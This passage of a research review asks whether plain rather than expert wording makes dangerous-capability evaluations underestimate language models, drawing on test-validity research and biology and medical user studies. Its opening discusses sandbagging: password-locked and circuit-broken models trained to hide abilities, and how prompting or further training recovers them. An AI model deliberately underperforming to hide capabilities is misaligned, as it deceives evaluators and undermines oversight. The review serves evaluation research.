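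Experiments in 2025 used a method called circuit breaking to hide abilities more deeply. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this method trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is absent. Prompts that gave worked examples or supplied the beginning of the model's answer brought out the ability in both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only further training succeeded.

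The contrast makes sense if a prompt has to overcome the lock only briefly for the model to choose the right letter, but continuously for it to write a correct program. Most dangerous tasks are more like writing a program. An improvement in multiple-choice scores after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that prompting is enough for a long task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals or their reasoning about the situation. But password-locked models are probably harder to unlock than models that underperform because of a prompt's register. Developers don't train models to fail on plain-language prompts, and an unintended weakness should be easier to train away than a deliberate lock.

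### When a change of register could still add something

None of these experiments added expert wording to the stronger methods, so its extra contribution can only be inferred. It is easiest to calculate for repeated attempts. If a plain prompt succeeds 30% of the time and an expert one 40%, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 97% and 99%, and the difference almost disappears. If the plain prompt succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the expert one once in twenty, a hundred attempts raise the chance to 10% for the plain prompt and 99% for the expert one. Register therefore matters most when the plain prompt almost never works. It also matters when nobody can check the answers, because extra attempts then help little.

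Further training on good demonstrations would probably close most of a register gap, because such training recovered password-locked abilities without the password, and training on one type of problem also recovered abilities on others. But an outside evaluator may be unable to train a company's model, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that good demonstrations may not exist once a model can do things that people can't.

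Tools and worked examples fall in between. Worked examples can themselves contain the expert's terms, so the wording of the question matters less. An agent with tools can look up a term it doesn't know, but wording still matters, since the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had tools and many still lost accuracy on paraphrases. Expert wording is most likely to reveal something new on a long, hard task that the model almost never completes from a plain prompt, when the evaluator can neither train the model nor show it a good solution.

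## What human testing has learned about the wording of questions

Researchers have studied the wording of exam questions for decades, mostly because schools test many children in a language they are still learning. Their experiments change a question's language but keep its content the same, which is also necessary for measuring a register gap. Simpler wording has helped students very little on average, though it seems to help some of them much more.

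### What a score is evidence of

Test designers use the term "construct" for the ability they want to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test's scores, not of the test itself. For example, if a model gets 62% on plainly worded medical questions, that score may be good evidence of how well it answers patients but poor evidence of how much medicine it knows.

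Messick describes two threats to such conclusions. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the ability affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy, when the format gives clues or some people already know the material. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test that happens to use a piece the musician has practised. A model that has memorised a benchmark question has the same advantage.

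A test can have both problems at once. An evaluation that has only multiple-choice questions in textbook prose covers too little, because the model never has to write a plan or make sense of a vague request. The same questions can also be too easy if their technical terms give the answer away, as the ending of a drug's name sometimes does.

Technical vocabulary can interfere with a test or be part of the skill being tested, depending on what the test is meant to measure. A child who can multiply but doesn't know the word "annual" may get a maths question wrong because of its wording. A doctor who doesn't know the word "oedema" can't read a colleague's notes, and one who can't connect it with a patient's "puffy ankles" will miss the symptom. A test of clinical competence should therefore probably include both terms.

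Messick calls deciding which difficulties are irrelevant to a test "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" described in a US teachers' council's standards. Reading demands also become relevant if the test is meant to predict performance in a job that involves reading. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to predict how well a model serves the public should keep lay wording in the test even if it lowers the score, while one who wants to know the most the model can do should count any loss from lay wording as irrelevant difficulty.

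### Medical terms and weaker diagnosticians

*How clinical features are presented matters to weaker diagnosticians* (Eva, Wood and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of jargon on medical graduates. The study used six cases from pilot questions for Canada's national qualifying exam, and each case had features of two different diagnoses. The features appeared in lay terms, in medical terminology, or with "semantic qualifiers", the abstract descriptions such as "acute" or "recurrent" that doctors use to sort symptoms. Some versions gave the features of one diagnosis in lay terms and those of the other in medical language.

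The choice of language in these mixed versions did not influence graduates of Canadian medical schools, but graduates of foreign schools were more likely to favour whichever diagnosis had the medical terms. Poor English doesn't explain this well, since the pattern also held among candidates born in North America. Among the foreign-trained graduates, the wording swayed those who did badly on the exam overall but not those who did well. Eva and colleagues conclude that the effect comes more from weak medical knowledge than from trouble with the language.

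The mixed cases measure how far candidates lean towards the illness described in more technical terms. That leaning is not an improvement or a sign of hidden ability. The study also found that the test ranked candidates most consistently when the whole case was in lay terms. Six cases are not many, but this finding is a reason to doubt that expert wording generally gives the better measurement.

In the small study *Found in translation*, 24 undergraduates learned to diagnose four invented psychiatric disorders, then diagnosed cases that fitted two of the disorders equally well. Their diagnoses depended partly on how familiar the symptom descriptions were, so they were not simply translating lay descriptions into standard terms and diagnosing from those. The original wording may likewise affect a model even after it restates a plain question in technical terms.

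Like Eva and colleagues' strong candidates, the leading models in Xia's experiment were almost equally accurate in every register. The three weaker models' accuracy also varied by only a few points, which was unexpected given the human result. But each of Xia's cases contained all the facts needed for one diagnosis, and wording is more likely to change the answer when two diagnoses fit about equally well.

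### Maximum and typical performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers use to select staff into tests of maximum performance, which measure what people can do at their best, and tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) found that the two kinds of test measure different but related things, with a correlation of 0.44. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance.

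This is probably because people try harder when they know somebody is watching, so differences in effort matter less. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 people search for information on the internet under typical- and maximum-performance conditions. Participants' motivation, including how hard they tried and for how long, was significantly higher under the maximum-performance condition.

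A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure a model's maximum performance. Plain questions with no further instructions may measure something closer to typical performance, because a model may simplify its answers for laypeople. An evaluator should at least ask for technical depth, allow long reasoning and follow up on omissions before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

An examiner can usually get people close to their best by telling them that the test matters and asking them to try hard. This may not work on a model. For example, telling models that they are experts has mostly failed to improve their factual accuracy. A model that recognises a test might also hold back, whereas most people try harder when they know they are being tested.

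### Simplifying the language of school tests

One of the best-known experiments on simplifying test questions is by Abedi and Lord (2001). Ehmke, Leiss and Heine (2025), in *Effects of linguistic demands of reality-based mathematical tasks*, describe how it gave 1,174 students questions from a national US mathematics assessment, along with versions of 20 of them in simpler language. The changes covered seven features of vocabulary and sentence structure. Researchers in this field usually report the result as a standardised difference:

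d = (average score with simple wording − average score with harder wording) / standard deviation of scores

Abedi and Lord found an effect size (d) of 0.09, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th if scores follow a bell curve. Students who were learning English, came from poorer families, or were in low-level and average mathematics classes gained more.

Ehmke and colleagues review several later experiments and add their own. For each experiment, the table lists the overall effect size (d) of simpler wording and the students who seemed to benefit most.

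| Experiment | Students | Overall effect | Who benefited most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedi and Lord (2001) | 1,174 | 0.09 | English learners, poorer students, and those in low-level and average classes |
| Johnson and Monroe (2004) | 1,232 | 0.05 in general education | Students in special education (0.17); no benefit for English learners |
| Haag and colleagues (2015) | 17,738 | Not significant | Possibly some multilingual students |
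| Ehmke and colleagues | 1,346 | 0.12 | The quarter with the weakest German (0.20) |

A 2010 experiment by Sato and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on scoring. The researchers randomly assigned about half the students in each class to simpler versions of 25 multiple-choice questions. Education Week (2010) reported that the effect was largest for English learners, smaller for other students with weak language skills and almost absent for the rest. WestEd's *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, a summary from the research organisation behind the study, presents simpler wording as a more accurate way to assess English learners' mathematics. But the researchers scored the answers in four ways, and according to Ehmke and colleagues, the difference between groups was significant in only one of them (d = 0.16), which was not the plain count of right answers.

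The experiment by Ehmke and colleagues is particularly useful here because it comes close to using information-matched pairs. In one of its five questions, Mr Stein lives in the German city of Trier, where petrol costs €1.50 a litre. It costs €1.20 in Luxembourg, but the drive there costs another €6. How much must he buy to make the trip worthwhile? The simple version has short sentences such as "His car will need gasoline soon." In the harder version, Mr Stein is "domiciled" in Trier and the level of fuel in his tank "is running low". Either way, the student has to solve

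1.50x > 1.20x + 6

which gives x > 20 litres. Students in northern Germany got 29.5% of the questions right in simple language and 24.0% in difficult language. The simple version did better for all five questions, but the difference was significant for only one of them, where it was 14 points.

The researchers also asked 72 mathematics teachers, with an average of 13 years in the classroom, to predict the results for an imaginary class. The teachers expected 53% of students to succeed with simple wording and 36% with difficult wording, a d of 0.73, about six times the real effect. Somebody who reads a plain and a technical version of an AI evaluation side by side may similarly overestimate how much the wording affects results.

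Observational studies also make wording look more important than experiments do. Walkington and colleagues (2018) analysed 20 years of questions from two large assessments and found that features such as word length and technical vocabulary were associated with difficulty. But harder mathematics tends to need longer descriptions, so the effects of the wording and the mathematics are mixed together. When Walkington and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed six features of algebra problems, they found little evidence that any single feature had a considerable effect on students in general. Comparing an AI benchmark in technical prose with a different one in everyday language would have the same flaw as the observational study.

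Most of these experiments provide little evidence about jargon. Ehmke and colleagues changed no mathematical terms, because their questions described everyday situations. In *Targeted Linguistic Simplification of Science Test Items for English Learners*, Rosebery, Wang and colleagues (2020) simplified 20 science questions for ten- and eleven-year-olds and gave both versions to 310 English learners and 1,580 other students. Two kinds of change affected only the language, and one of these replaced rare words that were not scientific terms. Neither kind affected the English learners' scores. Keeping the scientific terms makes sense in a science test, where knowing them is part of the subject, but it means the experiment didn't test the effect of replacing them.

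### What the meta-analyses agree and disagree about

Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020), in *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, combined the results of 26 studies of test accommodations, including simpler English, translations and dictionaries, for a total of 11,069 English learners. On average, the accommodations raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.28. No single kind had an average effect distinguishable from zero, and their estimate for simpler English was only about 0.05 in their simplest model.

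Earlier meta-analyses reached different conclusions. Rios and colleagues report that one from 2009 found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with only English dictionaries and glossaries helping. Another, from 2011, suggested that the best kind of help depends on how much time students have, although some of its estimates were based on two or three results. Li and Suen, in *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*, found an average effect of 0.157, almost the same as Rios and colleagues later found. Only how well students knew English significantly predicted the size of the effect. According to Rios and colleagues, the students with the weakest English gained 0.57 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd.

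Rios and colleagues did not confirm that last finding. In their analysis, students with weak English gained 0.23 standard deviations more than others, but the confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 0.77, so the extra benefit could be large or absent. Only four studies in this part of the analysis included a group with weak English. Half of the individual effects also came from samples of fewer than 100 students. The case for a small average effect is fairly good, but how much the weakest readers gain remains uncertain. Research on simpler English alone is no more consistent. Four studies in a review from NCEO, a US research centre on educational testing, had mixed results on whether it helps.

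*On the role of linguistic features for comprehension and learning* (Strohmaier, Ehmke and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 experiments on how 6,477 people learned from texts about science, technology and mathematics. Making the language less complex had no significant effect, but making the texts clearer and more elaborate helped. Elaboration usually adds information that the original left out. The AI experiments show a similar pattern, with larger effects mainly where the rewording changed the information.

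### How a small average can hide a large effect

Ehmke and colleagues' results show how an average can mislead. They fitted a statistical model to the chance of a right answer. For an average question and a student of otherwise average ability, it is

log(odds of a right answer) = −1.065 − 0.409H + 0.554L + 0.263HL

Here H is 1 for difficult wording and 0 for simple wording, and L is the student's language skill in standard deviations from the mean. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The last term lets the effect of wording depend on language skill.

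For a student one standard deviation below average in language, the equation gives a 17% chance of success with simple wording and 9% with difficult wording. For a student one standard deviation above average, the chances are 37% and 34%. Difficult wording nearly halves the weaker reader's chance but lowers the stronger reader's by less than a tenth. A class of mostly strong readers would show hardly any average effect.

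The same can happen across questions when there is only one test taker. A register gap of 2 points on 100 tasks could mean that a model does slightly worse on every task in plain wording, or that it goes from almost certain success to almost certain failure on two of them. The second case matters a lot if those two tasks are the dangerous ones, so an evaluator should look at individual tasks as well as the average.

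### Comparing people of equal ability

The standard way for test designers to find individual questions that put a group at a disadvantage is to check for differential item functioning. It occurs when people with equal overall ability, but from different groups, have unequal chances of getting a question right. Messick writes that the main target of these analyses is irrelevant difficulty that affects one group more than another.

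A simple comparison of the groups is not enough, because one may know more than the other. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of lower-ability people and 80% of higher-ability people get an item right. If 80% of group one and 20% of group two have higher ability, 76% of group one and 64% of group two will get it right. The groups differ by 12 percentage points even though equally able people are equally likely to get the item right in either group.

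The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this mistake by comparing people within strata of similar ability, usually judged by their total score on the test. In stratum k, let Aₖ and Bₖ be the numbers in group one with right and wrong answers, Cₖ and Dₖ the same numbers for group two, and Nₖ the total. The common odds ratio is

α = [ sum over k of (Aₖ × Dₖ / Nₖ) ] / [ sum over k of (Bₖ × Cₖ / Nₖ) ]

A value of 1 means that equally able people have the same odds in both groups. Here is an invented example with 200 people.

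| Stratum | Group one, right | Group one, wrong | Group two, right | Group two, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Higher ability | 40 | 10 | 35 | 15 |

The lower stratum contributes 30 × 30 / 100 = 9 to the top of the fraction and 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 to the bottom. The higher stratum contributes 40 × 15 / 100 = 6 and 10 × 35 / 100 = 3.5. So

α = (9 + 6) / (4 + 3.5) = 2.0

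Group one's odds of answering the item correctly are twice those of equally able people in group two, but group one isn't twice as likely to answer correctly. In the lower ability stratum, 60% of group one and 40% of group two got the item right. In the higher stratum, 80% and 70% did.

An odds ratio of 2 doesn't show why the groups differ. The item might contain a word that one group rarely hears, or it might test a part of the subject that one group never studied, which could be fair. Someone who understands the subject has to read the item and decide.

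The method can find an oddly worded question in an otherwise neutral test, but it can't detect a disadvantage that runs through the whole test. If the wording of every item puts group two at a disadvantage, that group's total scores fall too. The method then matches that group's members with less able people from group one, and no single item stands out. A benchmark written entirely in the prose of licensing exams could therefore pass this check and still have a large register gap.

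### How far the lessons apply to language models

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with young children, who may understand something but fail a test because they can't follow the instructions or put the answer into words. Psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* and found that more demanding ways of testing the same ability gave lower scores, with the largest difference for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

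That fits the finding that difficult wording hurts weak readers most. Strong models may still be affected, because a test taker can be weak in the language of the test, like the students who struggled with difficult wording, or in its subject, like the medical graduates whom jargon swayed. A leading model reads both plain and technical English fluently, so the school experiments suggest that neither should lower its score much. But it can be near the limit of its knowledge in a specialised field, where the medical graduates are the better comparison.

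Messick's two threats also apply to AI benchmarks. Xia's keyword grading introduced irrelevant variance in scoring, because it penalised models for repeating a patient's words. Jo and Wilson say most benchmarks phrase each question only one way. Such a benchmark suffers from underrepresentation if its makers want to draw conclusions about all the ways people might ask.

Differential item functioning is harder to apply to models because there are so few of them. In the worked case, even 200 people give only moderately strong evidence, with a p-value of about 0.035 in the usual test. If the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested showed the same proportions, the difference could easily be chance. Many models also learn from overlapping text, and developers often make new models by training existing ones further, so ten models that fail the same item may be closer to one test taker than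 to ten. A sample of students represents other students, but it is unclear what population a sample of models would represent.

In one respect, the effect of wording is easier to measure in models than in people. A student who answers a question in plain language will remember it when it reappears in technical language, so experimenters usually compare different students or risk practice effects. Rios and colleagues found effects 0.36 standard deviations larger in experiments where the same students took both versions than in experiments that compared separate groups, and practice may explain part of that difference. A model with no memory between conversations can answer both versions many times without practice effects. An evaluator can therefore measure the effect of wording on a single item for a single model, without needing a second model of equal ability for comparison.

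Repetition doesn't help if the model memorised the original wording in training, because it has the same advantage on every attempt. Schools can keep an exam secret until the day and write a new one the following year, but public AI benchmarks stay on the internet for years, often with their answers.

The human experiments also leave out one possible cause of a register gap. A model may infer from the wording who is asking and adjust its answer to suit them. A student in an exam knows that an examiner wrote the question, however simple its language, so has no reason to simplify the answer. The small effects in schools suggest that wording rarely stops a competent reader from understanding a question, but they don't rule out that a model could interpret a plainly worded question correctly and still give a less expert answer.

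## What happens when novices and experts do the asking

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts or had a model write them. People who use a model for their own purposes also choose which facts to mention, what to ask next and which answers to believe. Any of these choices can lower their results below the model's benchmark score, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself show that plain wording hides ability.

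Studies of users make two comparisons. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The user shortfall is how much worse people using the model do than the model does when an evaluator gives it the task directly. Both can be large if the model is far more useful than a search engine but people get only part of what it can do. Register could help explain the shortfall, since evaluators usually give the model text written by an expert and novices may not.

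### Novices with expert-written questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found both uplift and a shortfall. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between several leading models from mid-2025 and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most did just one, either with models or without.

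The main result is that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The table gives average scores, with a dash where the paper states no exact figure.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
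|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| One programming task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
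| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone beat the novices using models. The novices trailed by about 24 points on the molecular biology test and 18 on LAB-Bench. Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, but the study used only 18 of its questions, so a score of 27.8% is five right answers. A few participants also found its questions posted in full online. Long-Form Virology is a poor test of either comparison because the researchers gave the human participants the key scientific paper, accidentally left a required section out of their instructions, and scored models' refusals as zero.

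When the researchers gave the written tests to the models alone, they prompted each model with the complete technical text of the question and a list of 4 to 10 statements, without worked examples, and the model had to pick out all the true ones. The novices had the same text in a PDF and could copy it into the chat. At some point, 80.5% of model users asked for a direct answer, for instance by pasting in the question. A novice who pastes in the question sends the model the same words and facts as the evaluator, and much the same hints about who is asking, so register can't explain a shortfall on those questions.

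It is unclear how many questions that covers, because participants counted if they made even one such request. The percentages also fit fractions of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so they may count some people more than once. The researchers' platform logged users' messages to the models, but the published analysis of behaviour relies mainly on participants' notes about their work, so it shows what people said they used the models for and very little about how they worded their questions.

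A few of the notes describe prompts that went wrong. One participant got generic approaches to a design task until they asked for exact positions in a sequence. Another complained that a model looked for the best-matching answers when they wanted all the possible ones. In both cases the model seems to have lacked a clear instruction. The revised design prompt was probably more technical as well as more specific, so even this example doesn't separate the effect of jargon from the effect of added information.

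Other causes could easily account for much of the shortfall. About half the model users were at some point unsure which model's answer to trust, and Zhang and colleagues report that deferring to the models more was associated with better scores, so some novices probably saw a right answer and overruled it. The comparison with the best model also favours the models, because the researchers identified the best one after scoring, while novices had to choose without knowing the scores. Users spread their messages over several models, and the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of them.

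### Facts that users leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where users lose the benefit of a model. In the study, 1,298 UK adults each responded to up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines or trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

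On average, the models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The gap between the models alone and participants using them was much larger for naming relevant conditions, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants using models.

| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
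|---|---|
| The model receives the whole scenario and the question | 94.9% on average |
| The model talks with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% for every model |

The shortfall is at least 60 points. About 26 points of it arise by the time the model has replied. At least 34 arise afterwards, when participants leave out a relevant condition the model has already named, so poor recall by the model can't explain them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Casual wording might have made some answers vaguer and easier to overlook, but that would be a small and indirect effect of register.

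Plain vocabulary probably explains little of the earlier loss either, because the scenarios were in plain language. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms they could describe without specialist terms, and the models named a relevant condition from those descriptions 94.9% of the time. As in Xia's experiment with hospital records, ordinary words were enough when the facts were complete.

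Participants often left out relevant facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message lacked some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The other nine make up 30% of the sample, which is close to the share of all conversations in which the model never named a relevant condition. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't report whether the model failed to name one in those nine, but missing facts could plausibly account for most of the 26-point gap. Some of the rest may come from what participants asked, since a question about whether to see a doctor doesn't require a list of conditions.

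Ordinary instability in the model's answers also contributed. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model focused on the term "pre-eclampsia", a complication of pregnancy that was not central to the scenario. A technical term can lead the model to the wrong topic, and a layperson who has picked up a term may be more likely than a doctor to mislead it this way.

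The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to play a patient without medical knowledge, put medical terms into lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The drop from 94.9% does not isolate the effect of lay language, because the scenarios had little terminology to remove and the simulated patient also decided which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to report.

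(Grading by name could in principle have penalised participants who wrote a lay name for a condition, since the program compared spellings. But the researchers checked it against 200 answers scored by hand, and it missed only two correct ones.)

Questions that people type into search engines can leave out even more. The 222 questions in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* include "How do you fix numbness?", and the researchers gave each one to four chatbots with no other text. Physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, and one fault they could mark was failing to ask about the patient's history. Changing the question to "How do you treat hypoaesthesia?" would make it sound like a clinician's but add none of that history. The study didn't test such a version, so it doesn't show whether the technical term would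 have helped.

The same difficulty affects the one comparison here between experts' questions and the public's. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the sources that models cite support their claims. Its system, first described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), creates medical questions and scores the cited sources automatically. Yun and colleagues appear to be citing this study when they report that GPT-4's sources supported its answers better on experts' questions than on the public's.

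The two groups asked different things. Someone asking about their own unusual circumstances, for instance, may need advice that no single web page covers, however they phrase the question. A model can also give a correct answer and cite an unrelated page, so source support isn't the same as accuracy. Wu and colleagues offer good reasons to distrust models' references, but very little evidence about register.

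### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests leave out the practical side of biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks. The tasks modelled stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had access to the internet and to leading models with their safety classifiers turned off, while the other had only the internet. Participants received no training in the techniques and had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to use.

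Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed an effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

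Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known how to use the models effectively. They also note that benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test use experts' questions with technical terms, although people often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices. Novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong. This explanation is plausible and a good reason not to equate a benchmark score with uplift. But it involves knowledge and judgement as well as vocabulary, and the trial doesn't separate their effects.

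The trial's data only weakly support the idea about prompting skill. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, which the researchers take as a hint that the quality of prompts matters more than their number. It could equally mean that struggling participants asked for more help. The estimate is also very imprecise. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use might have helped a lot.

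If prompting skill were the main limit, people with more experience of models should have gained more from having them. The researchers checked this in an exploratory analysis of the cell-growing task, where enough people succeeded to make it possible. They estimated a ratio of odds ratios:

ratio = (effect of having models, at one standard deviation more experience) / (effect of having models, at average experience)

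A ratio above 1 would mean that experienced people benefited more, as hypothesized. The ratio was 0.57 for prior experience with models (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.16) and 0.68 for prior experience of biology (0.34 to 1.36). Both are below 1, but neither differs significantly from it.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis. Participants rated their own experience with models, which is a crude measure of skill, and everybody had four hours of training with them before the trial. The range of biology experience was narrow because the researchers had excluded anybody with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. The analysis compares novices with slightly more experienced novices, so it can't show what a trained biologist would have got from the same models. Testing prompting skill properly would have required a measure of prompt quality or a group with much better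 training.

Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with prompts. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. The models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have got better answers by asking differently, or might have spotted the mistakes.

### Rival explanations of the shortfall

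The user studies suggest several reasons why people get less from a model than its benchmark score implies. The table shows the best evidence for each reason and whether rewriting the user's message in expert register, without adding facts, would probably help.

| Explanation | Evidence | Would expert wording alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave out facts | 16 of 30 conversations in Bean and colleagues began with incomplete information | No |
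| Users don't know what to ask | Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause | Probably not |
| Users misread or ignore answers | Relevant conditions came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers | Very little |
| Users make too little use of the model | 40% of model users in Hong and colleagues never uploaded an image, though heavier use didn't clearly help | No |
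| The model's answers are unreliable | Very similar messages got opposite medical advice | Perhaps, if the wording cues better knowledge |
| Users write in plain language | No study tested it separately | Yes |

None of these studies isolates the effect of register, because none of them assigned it. Novices wrote their own messages, and people who know less about a subject differ in the facts they include, their follow-up questions and their ability to judge the reply, as well as in their vocabulary. Nobody reworded the novices' messages as an expert would, without adding anything, and sent them to the same model. Comparing users with a model alone doesn't isolate register either, because the evaluator's prompt also contains the complete task and leaves out the user's final decision.

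The medical study gives a rough upper limit on the effect of plain wording. Even if plain wording caused all of the loss that occurred before the model replied, it would explain only about 26 points of a shortfall of 60 or more. Its share is much smaller than that, because incomplete messages account for much of the loss. In the biology tests, plain wording explains none of the shortfall on questions that novices pasted in. The laboratory trial gives no limit, because it didn't score models alone on the same tasks. All the models in these studies date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

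### Mathematics with and without an expert's guidance

Expert users might still get more out of a model than anyone can by pasting in a question. In an essay on prompting, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that subject expertise is the most important skill. Some readers objected that expertise couldn't be necessary, because OpenAI's prompts for its mathematics results were inexpert.

However, even an inexpert prompt can contain expert language. A mathematical problem is usually a short statement in precise terms that contains everything a solver needs, so a single prompt can supply both expert register and complete information. A plain version would often leave out some of that information. For instance, the Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on one line, and telling a model that the prime numbers are spread out "as evenly as possible" would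 not give it a statement to prove. If the readers are right about the prompts, a technical statement of a problem may sometimes be enough without an expert's guidance, but that wouldn't show how the model would do with an everyday description.

In mathematics, too, people can use technical language without having the expertise to understand it. Anybody can type "prove the Riemann hypothesis" or copy a problem from a list. When a field has written down its open questions exactly, a novice can easily use the experts' wording, as participants could with the biology tests, but a patient with a headache has no such text to copy.

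Goedecke's main example of expert prompting is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a newly found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. Tao wrote short messages, suggested ideas and rarely followed the model's advice on what to do next. Goedecke noticed that ChatGPT's replies were much more concise than those Goedecke gets on mathematics, and argues that Tao's evident expertise put the model into a mode for talking to mathematicians.

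That could well be an effect of who seems to be asking, but shorter replies aren't necessarily better, and the comparison is between two people having different conversations. Goedecke also gives most of the credit to Tao's understanding. Suggesting an idea gives a model mathematical information, which is a different kind of help from phrasing the request well. One message in the essay, "This looks more complex than I was hoping for," contains no technical terms. A novice could type it, but only someone who had followed the argument would know when it was true. So an expert's best prompts can be in plain English, and a novice who imitated Tao's style would still lack his judgement.

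Some readers called OpenAI's prompts inexpert. Goedecke replies that the company had expert mathematicians to check and filter the model's output, and that nobody can yet skip this step. This is only partly right, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but a user doesn't need to follow the whole argument to know that it works. Bean and colleagues' participants had no equivalent check, which may be why so many of them left out a correct condition after the model had named it.

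## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations miss risk for lack of expert wording

The claim that safety tests underestimate dangerous abilities because of their wording depends on four premises:

1. The evaluations use plain wording.
2. Models do worse with plain wording.
3. The people who might misuse a model would use expert wording.
4. Other ways of drawing out a model's ability don't close the gap.

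All four have to hold for the same test. The argument fails as a general claim about current practice, mainly because specialists write much of the test material in their own technical language. It is more plausible for a test that describes a long, hard task in everyday words, when the people of concern are specialists and the evaluator has made little effort to draw out what the model can do.

### Who writes the tests

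The Virology Capabilities Test, with its technical questions from experts, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that evaluations use plain wording.

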